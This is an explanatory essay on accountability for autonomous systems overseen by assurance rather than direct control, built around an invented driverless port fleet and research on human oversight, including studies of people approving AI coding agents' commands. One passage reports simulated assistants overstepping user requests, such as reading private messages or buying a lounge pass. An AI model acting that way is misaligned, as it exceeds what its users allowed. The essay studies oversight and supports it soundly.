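# Accountability for autonomous systems that people oversee through assurance instead of direct control

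## What does it mean to oversee a system through assurance?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person directing or approving each one. Examples include driverless trains and cars, as well as some weapons, share-trading programs and AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps of their own). People oversee such systems through direct control or through assurance. Direct control means that a person chooses or approves individual actions, or can override them in time to change the result. Assurance means that people use testing, analysis, monitoring and independent review to try to establish justified confidence that the system will behave acceptably. Someone then relies on that confidence to decide whether the system may run and within what limits. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to somebody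 who can judge it and impose consequences. It is harder to assign under assurance because the person who allowed the system to run was not there when it acted.

In an invented example, a port runs 40 driverless vehicles that carry containers between the quay and the storage stacks. Two people sit in a control room with a map of the yard, camera feeds and a stop button for each vehicle. Neither drives. Eight months ago, the port's operations director signed the approval to start the fleet after reading a test report and a letter from an outside inspection firm. The example is close to real practice. Maritime Professional's *HPH Trust Unveils Hong Kong's First Autonomous Truck Fleet* (2026) describes six trucks with no driver's cab working alongside ordinary vehicles at a container terminal. Managers there had struggled to find enough drivers, according to the South China Morning Post.

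The developer is the company that designed the vehicles and trained their software. The operator is the port company, which uses them. European Union law calls these two the provider and the deployer. An overseer is anyone with authority to start, limit or stop the system. Authority is the recognised power to decide whether and how people use the system. The director is the main overseer. The two controllers are lesser overseers because they can halt a vehicle but cannot raise its speed limit or send it somewhere new. The assurer is the inspection firm, which tests or audits the system for people who will rely on the result. The regulator is a public body that sets the rules, can demand the evidence and can close the fleet down.

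The director approved the vehicles only for use in a fenced yard, at up to 25 kilometres an hour, in lanes that people on foot are supposed to keep out of. The places, conditions and tasks she approved make up the operating domain.

### Control during operation and control before it

In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), John McDermid, a software engineer who directed a research programme on assuring autonomy, writes that people can control a system during operation, by intervening and overriding what it does, or beforehand, by judging whether it is safe, ethical, lawful and well enough understood to run. McDermid concludes that human control is always possible, which is true only if the decision to deploy counts as control. A sceptic may object that this definition is too broad, because the director who approves deployment cannot stop vehicle 17 from hitting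 someone on a left turn. But in giving that approval, the director decided whether vehicle 17 would be moving, how fast and where, which is more than the controllers ever decide.

An override needs time, knowledge and skill, and controllers at the port can quickly run short of each. At 25 kilometres an hour, a vehicle covers about seven metres a second. If a worker steps out ten metres ahead, a controller has roughly a second and a half to notice the right feed among 40 vehicles, understand it and press the right button, which nobody can do reliably. The same controller has plenty of time to intervene if a badly seated container is two minutes from a gate. The port's controllers therefore have direct control over some hazards and none over others.

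The less obvious condition is knowledge, which McDermid argues should come from somewhere other than the system. A judge can check a computer's recommendation on a prison sentence against case law and training, but a controller whose only information is the vehicle's own message that the path is clear has no way to check it and will tend to click "OK". Fixed yard cameras or a radio link to the crane crew would help. Where no independent source exists, the person adds little, and assurance must again rest on evidence about the machine. Skill also fades with disuse. Controllers who used to drive port tractors will be worse at recovering a stuck vehicle after two years of watching screens, unless the port makes them practise.

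Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reach a similar list from philosophy and psychology. They say an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the job. The first condition rules out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Their example for self-control could describe the port's own control room, where watching a driverless fleet may be so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. The director therefore needs evidence about the people as well as the equipment before relying on an override. This includes whether the controllers notice staged faults at four in the morning, and whether they press the button when they should or have learnt to trust the vehicles too much.

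*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how people's sense of responsibility changes when a system limits what they can do. In the experiment, 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, with a support system that left each of them six, four, two or one of the possible actions. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants with one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but it made no significant difference whether people had two options or six. The single-option group also chose more accurately, because the simulated support never removed the right answer. The participants were lay people watching videos, and the study measured how responsible they felt, not whether they were responsible. Still, the trade-off between accuracy and felt responsibility is a problem for anyone who keeps a person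 at the controls both to improve safety and to answer for the result. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "illusion of control" for oversight in which people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

### The automatic off switch and the minimum risk state

Where no person can step in but stopping is safe, engineers can build the intervention into the machine. McDermid gives the example of the stock exchange, where computers suspend trading in a share once its price leaves a set range. At the port, a vehicle brakes when its sensors detect an obstacle or when it loses track of its position.

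The director now needs confidence that the switch will detect the limit of acceptable behaviour reliably, in every situation the vehicle will meet, and early enough to prevent harm. The stop itself must also be safe, since halting underneath a descending container, for example, would not make the vehicle safer. McDermid asks for a similar level of assurance where a person holds the switch but relies on information from the system to decide when to use it. The evidence has to treat that person as part of the automatic mechanism.

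Some systems cannot simply stop and have to keep working until they reach what engineers call a minimum risk state. A driverless car may need a few tens of seconds to pull over. A ship may need several days to reach port, or may have to hold its position until a rescue crew arrives. A port vehicle that develops a fault on a rail crossing has to get off the crossing before it stops. These systems are the hardest to assure, because the evidence must show that they stay safe while part of the system, possibly the AI, is broken.

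Developers of systems this complex commonly write a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A person, often at a regulator, then accepts or rejects it. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) intend the safety case in *The Safety of Autonomy* to support the decision the port director made about whether to deploy. They note that a person's part in running an autonomous system may be reduced to starting it.

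Such a decision gives no basis for confidence outside the stated use and stated environment. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes, without unacceptable risks, while it operates within its defined scope. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) adds that assurance is never permanent, because surroundings change. If the port repaves the quay or lets a second contractor's lorries into the yard, the inspection firm's letter no longer describes the site accurately.

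### Most systems mix the two

Few real systems run on assurance alone. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts human involvement by what would happen without the person. Someone acting as a "gate" must contribute or nothing happens, while someone acting as a "switch" can step into a process that runs without them. The paper describes a car that combines both with a third kind of involvement. The car changes lanes only if the driver confirms, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct. The driver can influence the braking only beforehand, by adjusting how sensitive it is, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory involvement.

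Control at the port divides in the same way. A controller must approve any trip outside the fence and may reroute a vehicle inside it. Whoever set the trigger distance months ago controls emergency braking. Other people work on slower cycles. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the controllers' real-time oversight from systemic oversight and compliance oversight. An engineer might provide systemic oversight by reviewing the month's near misses and retuning the software, while a compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts.

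Adding a person does not always make a system safer. McDermid and colleagues suspect that cars that share control with a driver may be riskier than cars that do all the driving, because it is hard to supervise the car and take over from it.

As the machine does more, the timing of people's important decisions changes. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, borrow a list of the supervisor's tasks from Thomas Sheridan's work on supervisory control: planning the task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning for the next time. With more automation, oversight can depend less on monitoring and intervening, and more on planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. At the port, the braking distance that somebody chose in the spring protects the worker who steps into the lane.

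Baum and Laux explain in a footnote why some design choices count as oversight, even though every design choice constrains what a machine will later do. Their answer is that an overseer can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits, whereas a choice that nobody can revisit is only design. By that test, a director who signs off once and never looks at the fleet again has stopped overseeing it.

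### Who is responsible for one accident

Suppose vehicle 17 hits a mechanic kneeling beside a stalled tractor on a wet night in the ninth month, and breaks her leg. Salt had built up on the vehicle's cameras. The developer's manual called for daily cleaning, but the maintenance manager had cut this to once a week without telling the director or the inspection firm. The developer had trained the software on lightly soiled images, and the software failed to classify the kneeling figure in time. A controller saw the warning one second before the impact. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a fictitious ship collision with loosely the same faults, and uses it to distinguish four senses of "responsible" taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

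Causal responsibility is the widest kind of responsibility. Under the test that Porter and colleagues suggest, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. The salt, the cleaning schedule, the training images, the mechanic's position, the vehicle's failure to brake and the director's signature all meet this test. Porter and colleagues stress that causing harm is necessary for blame or liability but not sufficient. People forget this easily enough that NHS England has advised its patient-safety investigators against using the word "cause" at all.

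Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The maintenance manager had to keep the cameras clean, the developer had to account for salt at a seaport, and the inspection firm had to check what it vouched for. Porter and colleagues also test whether a duty was fair to assign. It should be clear, suited to the context, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A duty to prevent all collisions is unfair to assign to two people watching 40 vehicles, because they can't achieve it even if they do nothing wrong.

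Moral blame has further conditions. The person must have helped cause the result, been able in practice to choose otherwise, been in a position to foresee it, and fallen short of a duty or of ordinary care for others. The controller with one second to act could not have chosen otherwise. The maintenance manager could have, and anyone working beside the sea could have foreseen the salt. It is less clear that the developer's engineers should have foreseen a kneeling figure seen through that much salt. The director signed freely and could have foreseen that maintenance might slip, so whether she is to blame depends largely on whether she had arranged to be told if it did. The vehicle cannot be blamed, since it had no choice about what it did. In practice the controller may get the blame anyway, as the person nearest to the accident. Porter and colleagues describe people in that position as "moral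 crumple zones", or as "liability sinks" when the burden is legal.

Liability, the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, has its own tests. For negligence, the mechanic must show that someone owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that the injury was of a kind the duty covered. The cleaning schedule makes that fairly easy, and the port company may have to pay for its manager's carelessness even if the company itself was not careless. A claim against the developer for a defective product may fall under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. Her lawyer might well prefer to argue about dirty cameras than about training images, because dirt is easier to prove. Some regulatory offences also require no guilty mind, but they allow a due diligence defence to anyone who shows that they took all reasonable precautions.

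That leaves accountability, which Porter and colleagues use to mean deserving blame. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it more narrowly and usefully as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what they did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. After the accident, the regulator is one forum and a court may be another. The director has to tell them what evidence she had read, why she thought it was enough, and how she expected to find out if the port stopped meeting the conditions that evidence depended on. She owes them that explanation even if it is a good one and nobody blames her.

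Whether she can give it depends on the work people did before the fleet started operating. Researchers at the University of York distinguish tracing responsibility, which means following an outcome back to the people whose decisions led to it, from allocating responsibility, which includes settling in advance who holds which duties. They expect assurance to matter more for both as systems become more autonomous. If the director's approval listed daily cleaning as a condition and named someone to report on it every month, an investigator could trace the lapse in an afternoon. If it recorded only that the vehicles had passed their tests, both the manager and the director can say they weren't told what they needed to know, in his case that the cleaning mattered and in hers that it had stopped.

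## Why do operators rely on assurance instead of staying in control?

To keep direct control of her fleet, the port director would have needed 40 drivers on every shift, one in each vehicle, instead of two controllers. Cost and staffing explain much of the move from control to assurance, but in some jobs no number of staff could keep direct control.

### Some events are over before anyone can act

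Warships carry automatic guns such as the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper as a last defence against incoming threats. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes how the crew switch the gun on and set limits, such as a target's speed and angle of approach. The system then searches for, tracks and fires at whatever fits those limits, including anything friendly. A supervisor can disable the gun, but nobody approves each shot. Machines that act faster than their supervisors can are not new, since engineers developed these guns in the 1970s without AI.

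Much of the general argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a plant because they think operators are unreliable, but then leave those operators the tasks they could not automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Whether operators can take over depends on how much time they have. If the plant can run safely for several minutes while they work out what is wrong, a manual shutdown is enough. If a failure develops within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. She advised against building the plant if engineers could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

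An operator also cannot confirm in real time that a computer is following its rules if it weighs more variables than a person can, and does so faster. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, since the operator then has nothing better to judge the decisions by.

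### How many vehicles can one person tend?

Most of what happens at the port is slower than this. Vehicles get stuck behind badly parked lorries or stop in front of plastic sheeting, and a controller has time to help. Researchers who study people working with robots have a formula, known as fan-out, for how many vehicles one controller can look after.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, start from two quantities. Neglect time is how long, on average, a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable threshold. Interaction time is how long, on average, the person then needs to bring it back to its best. The number of robots that one person can manage is at most

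fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The division gives the number of other robots the person can serve while the first runs untended, and the 1 adds the first one back. If a port vehicle runs for 19 minutes and then needs one minute of help, one controller can cover 19 ÷ 1 + 1 = 20 vehicles. Two controllers can cover 40 with no time to spare.

Two controllers can cover all 40 vehicles only if each helps one vehicle for a minute, turns to the next, and gets back to the first after exactly 19 minutes, when it needs help again. This schedule leaves no time for breaks. It also assumes that a controller understands each vehicle's situation immediately, which Crandall and colleagues recognize is unrealistic, because a robot's performance may keep falling while its operator works out what is happening. If that takes half a minute, each intervention lasts a minute and a half and the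 fan-out falls to 13 whole vehicles. Two controllers could then cover 26 of the 40.

Several vehicles may also need help at once. Suppose that they call at random, still after 19 minutes on average, and that each call takes a minute on average. If both times follow the exponential distribution, the usual simplifying assumption in queueing theory, a vehicle waits about three minutes for the controller's attention, and between three and four of her 20 vehicles are out of action at a typical moment. That wait is a nuisance if it delays a container, but much worse if the vehicle has stopped on a rail crossing. The calculation also assumes that vehicles need help independently, but the port's vehicles share lanes and weather. If a burst of salt spray blinds the cameras on ten vehicles at once, the last one in the queue waits nine minutes.

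The formula gives a quite different answer for sudden hazards. Neglect time describes how performance declines on average, so a vehicle with a neglect time of 19 minutes can still come upon a kneeling mechanic in the fourth minute. If that hazard unfolds in two seconds, the controller can safely look away for two seconds at most. Putting two seconds into the formula in place of 19 minutes gives a fan-out of 1.03, which amounts to one driver per vehicle. The director can use fan-out to estimate how many people she needs for routine help, but it gives her no reason to think that they will prevent a collision.

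Even for routine help, the formula tends to overestimate how many robots a person can manage. In a study reported in *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), the two most common versions both did so. The paper attributes this to neglect time, which mixes up how long a robot can actually run unattended with how long the person believes it can. The further apart these are, the fewer robots the person manages. At the port, a nervous controller who checks each vehicle after nine minutes instead of 19 has time for only ten vehicles.

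Real fleets already run at higher ratios than the port's. The robotaxi company Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* that it had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. If every car were on the road at once, each would have to run for at least 42 minutes for every minute of help. The agents advise the cars and do not drive them, so the ratio may well be comfortable, but outsiders cannot tell without knowing how often remote staff step in. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Waymo and six other companies answered written questions from Senator Markey, but none of them disclosed that frequency.

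### Watching wears out attention and skill

A controller assigned to a single vehicle would watch one screen for a whole shift, waiting for something that almost never happens. Citing vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed, and people stop checking one that has worked for years. Some managers made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them alert, but Bainbridge objected that people can copy out numbers without taking them in.

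Giving the watcher more to do creates a different problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on people who monitor automated systems and finds that complacency, meaning too little checking of a machine that usually works, appears when other tasks compete for their attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. The port's controllers work under these conditions, since they approve trips outside the fence while they are meant to be watching everything inside it. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over contrary evidence, seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people have to account for their decisions, all of which operators can influence.

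Skill is harder to protect, because good automation takes away operators' practice. An experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again, and is called on only when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone monitoring an automated plant who must act at once has no such preparation. Bainbridge recommended short spells of manual control on every shift, or else simulator training, although operators can't rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training,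 which a company that automates to save on staff is unlikely to expect.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They cite studies in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, or assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. The paper argues for a position without testing it, and some of its evidence comes from self-reports and early findings. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that testing before deployment cannot cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so somebody still has to judge its actions as it runs. This weakens the case for replacing tired human overseers with assurance. They want developers to build in pauses that make people think, and employers to rotate overseers and keep their skills up. If they are right about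 the limits of both testing and human oversight, operators cannot rely on either to make up for the other's weaknesses, and have to restrict what the agent is able to do.

### What people do with an approve button

AI agents have made it possible to measure some of this, because the software records each time a person approves or rejects a request. Most of the figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since most of the commands are probably harmless. The same users' 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans is more informative. It shows that they can say no, and that they do so more often when asked about a whole course of action. Other users have stopped reviewing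 commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with approval switched off.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check, a separate program that reviews each action, blocked 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests, whereas fatigue does not affect the automated check. These are bad results for human approval, but Anthropic sells the automated check, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose. A programmer guarding a live customer database would presumably take more care, but nobody measured how much more.

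A smaller experiment had a different result. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who approved every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the seven. When a model let routine actions through and referred the rest to the person, people blocked 53.9%. The model had referred all seven, so a person had approved every one that got through. Participants who set standing rules in advance blocked the fewest, about 40%. Most of their rules only required the assistant to ask, and when it did, they approved more readily than the other groups.

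So making decisions in advance is not always safer than approving every action. Differences between the experiments may explain the gap in their results. Yan's participants answered at most 18 requests in about 11 minutes, all in plain language and about matters that anyone understands, while Anthropic's testers read commands, some of them dozens of times. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble between agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed the command without its effect on the files. A person who approves "python3 setup.py", for example, agrees to run whatever that script contains, which the request does not show.

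People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's models through its public API. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with roughly 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble, which would be a sensible use of limited attention. But *Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work, without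 any growth in trust. Usage logs alone cannot show which explanation is right. It is also a little worrying that some form of human oversight covered 87% of the agents' actions on simple tasks through the public API, but only 67% on complex ones.

Governments mostly still require human oversight. European Union law requires it for high-risk AI, and *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) finds the same idea throughout current American policy. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 human oversight policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. It also concludes that requiring this oversight anyway makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and helps vendors and agencies avoid accountability. Green proposes instead that an agency justify using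 the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

### Is the loss of control a choice?

Operators partly create the conditions that make direct control impractical. The port chose to run 40 vehicles with two controllers, and to run them at 25 kilometres an hour. At 8 kilometres an hour, a controller would have about four and a half seconds to react to a worker stepping out ten metres ahead, which might be enough for someone watching one vehicle. Management also chooses the threshold in the fan-out formula, and a company that tolerates worse performance gets a longer neglect time and can employ fewer people. For AI agents, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy does not follow automatically from capability, because a developer can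 give the same system more freedom or less. Automatic review also has commercial appeal. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes human review as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel, and Anthropic says that teams using automatic review submit about 25% more code changes.

These are decisions, as the objection says, and somebody should have to answer for them. But keeping a person in control would not always have been safer. A ship's crew did not choose the speed of the missile, and a gun that waited for their approval would protect them less. Emergency braking at the port is similar. By contrast, a trading firm whose program buys and sells in milliseconds chose that pace to beat its rivals, and could trade more slowly if it accepted less profit.

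Most cases are less clear than these, but the director could test hers. She could stage the same faults under the present arrangement, then with four controllers, then with one rested controller per vehicle, and then with the vehicles at half speed. If the controllers catch many more faults when there are more of them or the vehicles go slower, then the port gave up control to save money or time. If a rested controller watching a single vehicle still misses most of the faults, the task is too fast or too dull for people, and the money is better spent on the brakes than on more controllers.

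Assurance has to be compared with human control at its best, and there is little evidence of that kind for AI agents. Anthropic compared its automated check with people clicking through long runs of requests, which is close to the worst way to use human reviewers. It did not compare the check with a rested reviewer who sees five serious decisions a day, described in plain language. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that such a reviewer might do fairly well. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

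The same test applies to assurance, which has its own characteristic failure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that people who only set objectives and review overall results can supervise far more activity, but they notice harm to individuals late. It recommends keeping individual approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people. The port already does a version of this by requiring a controller to approve every trip outside the fence. The director would need to know how many trips the controllers have refused, and whether they would refuse a bad one at the end of a night shift.

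## Why should responsibility follow authority over a system?

The port director was at home on the night vehicle 17 hit the mechanic, and she could not have stopped it. The argument for holding her accountable anyway rests on four claims. She could have prevented the injury months earlier by refusing to approve the fleet or by approving it on stricter terms. She could have demanded more information before she signed. She or her employer gained from the decision, and she took the job knowing that it included such decisions. If these claims are true, it is fair to require her to explain the approval, and to face consequences if she gave it carelessly.

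The power to prevent the harm matters most, but if it were the only test, too many people would be responsible. The bank that lent the port the money for the vehicles could also have prevented the accident, by refusing the loan. Unlike the bank, the director had the job of deciding whether the vehicles were safe enough and could set the terms on which they ran. She could have halved the speed limit in rain, or closed any lane where someone was repairing a tractor.

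The overseer who approves the system can ask questions, so ignorance excuses her less than it excuses the controllers, who know only what their screens show them. She can refuse to sign until the developer has tested the cameras with salt on the lenses, and if she can't follow the results, she can pay somebody who can. If she could have asked and didn't, she is partly responsible for her own ignorance.

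Benefiting from a system is a weaker reason to hold someone responsible for it. The port saves the wages of 38 people on every shift while the mechanic risks a broken leg, which is a good reason for the port to pay her. But the saving does little to justify blaming a director on a fixed salary, and a hospital manager who gains nothing from a new monitoring system still has to answer for approving it.

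It is fair to hold people responsible for a system if they accepted the role knowing what it involved and could have refused it. British defence guidance makes this a rule. According to *What does Responsibility mean in the context of AI development*, the designated duty holder should not accept accountability for a system unless satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to its risks. This gives an official a reason to refuse before deployment, when refusing can still do some good, although the rule won't help much if refusing would end the official's career.

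Making people answer for what they approve also has a practical benefit, since it gives them a reason to read the test report. But the same pressure can make overseers too cautious. For example, if tractors with drivers injured four people a year and a driverless fleet would injure one, a director who feared blame for that one injury might keep the drivers, and nobody would hold her responsible for the three injuries she could have prevented. Reviewers should therefore judge both approvals and refusals by whether they were reasonable compared with the alternatives, given the evidence the director had or should have had.

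### Overseers who were misled, powerless or new

Suppose the developer had left a dozen failed wet-weather braking tests out of its report. The director could still have refused to sign, but she had no reason to, because she had asked the right question and the developer had answered it falsely. Most of the blame then falls on the developer, though the director still has to explain what she asked for, whether she had any independent check, and whether something in the report should have made her suspicious. Once she learns about the missing tests, letting the fleet run on any further wet night is her own decision.

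An overseer who lacks the power to stop a system is not responsible for failing to stop it. Suppose the port's safety manager has the title "system owner" but can only write memos, and only head office can stop the fleet. He is not responsible for failing to stop the vehicles, even though he accepted the role, may have all the information, and may even get a bonus when the fleet does well. He is responsible for what he could do, which was to warn head office clearly and to refuse a title that misdescribed his job. If he sent the warning, head office has to answer for ignoring it.

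The director's successor, who takes over in the tenth month, had no part in approving the fleet. If vehicle 17 hits someone on her first morning, she has very little to answer for. By her sixth month she has had time to read the approval, find out about the cleaning schedule and limit the fleet, so letting it run has become her decision as well. She may also have less power to stop it by then, because the port has let its drivers go and sold the tractors. Stopping the fleet would have delayed a project under her predecessor, but now it would close the quay. Her employer created that dependence, and a fair judgement of her would take this into account, along with whether she had arranged any way of running the port without the fleet.

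All three cases suggest that a person named on an organisation chart should count as having authority only if they have a power they can use and the information needed to use it.

### Matching responsibility to ability and authority

Engineers who design shared control between people and machines have tried to state this more exactly. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, connect ability, authority, control and responsibility with accountability. Frank Flemisch and an earlier group of colleagues had worked out how the first four should match in a project on highly automated cars. By ability they meant the skill and resources, including time, to perceive a situation, choose an action and carry it out. Authority is what someone is allowed to do, and control is influencing events so that they go the way one prefers.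 Responsibility, for this purpose, is the kind that people assign beforehand. The rule they proposed amounts to

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

where each term covers a portion of the control task. Nobody should be responsible for more than they are allowed to control, or have permission to control more than they are able to. By this test, too, the port should not make its controllers responsible for collisions that they have permission but no time to prevent.

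Flemisch and colleagues also separated the authority to control a car from the authority to change who controls it. In their test cars, the software could take over for emergency braking, or bring the car to a safe stop when a drowsy driver ignored repeated alarms. Otherwise, it could only suggest a change. They broke their own rule in one place because the law at the time required that drivers could always override the machine. Drivers therefore kept the right to override emergency braking, even though they react too slowly in that situation to use it well. Here the law created a mismatch between authority and ability, though law can also correct one.

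The rule has two weaknesses when applied to overseers. First, read literally, it makes an executive who never reads the incident reports less responsible for the fleet, because that executive is less able to control it. Overseers therefore also need a duty to maintain their ability to control the system by keeping up their knowledge and staff. Second, the rule protects people from responsibility without authority, but it permits an owner to have complete authority and no responsibility. Flemisch and colleagues partly address this by adding that whoever had more control should carry more of the responsibility, and this principle makes the director responsible.

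In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods described the mismatch between authority and responsibility from the operator's side. Companies were then building programs to diagnose faults and illnesses, and Woods imagined one that gathers data through its user and then offers a solution. The user is responsible for the outcome and may in principle overrule the program, but in practice can only accept or reject what it produces. Woods expected some people in this "double bind" to reject everything, finding grounds to call the machine unreliable, and others never to overrule it, because the consequences of being wrong against its advice would be too serious for them. He contrasted this with referring a patient to a human specialist, who normally takes over both the authority and the responsibility.

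Richard Cook, an anaesthetist, later applied the idea to hospitals with Woods. In *Operating at the Sharp End* (1994), they defined the double bind as having responsibility for an outcome without authority to take the actions one sees as necessary. Strict procedures can cause it as easily as machines can. They describe a study of an industrial organisation whose managers wanted workers both to follow written procedures exactly and to adapt when conditions changed. Workers who followed the procedures exactly sometimes could not do the job adequately, and waiting for permission to deviate slowed production. If they deviated without permission and something went wrong, they were held responsible. Cook and Woods said the research was limited but consistently showed that organisations that split authority from responsibility cope worse with surprises. The double bind is therefore dangerous as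 well as unfair, because the port keeps its controllers to handle surprises.

### The moral crumple zone and the death in Tempe

After an accident, the person in the double bind easily becomes what Porter and colleagues call a "moral crumple zone". The term comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), which examines how responsibility falls on a human operator who had limited control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

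One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, when the reactor was losing water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had tolerated trouble with a clogged pipe for weeks. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been minor. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that "human error" almost always means the operator's error and hardly ever the designer's or the manager's.

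Elish's discussion of aviation is harder to reconcile with the authority argument. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority over its operation, so responsibility appears to follow authority. But software now does most of the flying, and Elish points out that the rule has stayed the same while control has spread to other people. A regulator can therefore turn someone into a crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over, simply by declaring that they have authority.

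Operators do not always take the blame for an accident. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame went to the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the fault, and that the accidents were investigated for months before they were publicized. She expects crumple zones mainly where an accident makes news at once.

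On 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber's system disabled the Volvo's own safety features while it was driving, and Elish cites an expectation that those features would have braked the car in time. Within days, television stations were repeatedly showing a video of the driver looking down just before the impact. Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible.

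Elish wrote before the main legal decisions. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. That November the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers as contributing factors. Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one some months before the crash. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, stopped testing in Arizona, and sold its self-driving business at the end of 2020.

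Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits the way blame was shared out in this case better than it fits the verdict on the driver. She deserved some blame, since the investigators found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or soften it. But other people had decided to disable the Volvo's braking and to leave one person alone with the kind of uneventful watching that Bainbridge had warned against 35 years earlier. They could foresee a distracted driver and had the authority to plan for one. The company paid money and lost a business, but the only person a court convicted was the one with the least authority over the test programme.

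### What military commanders answer for

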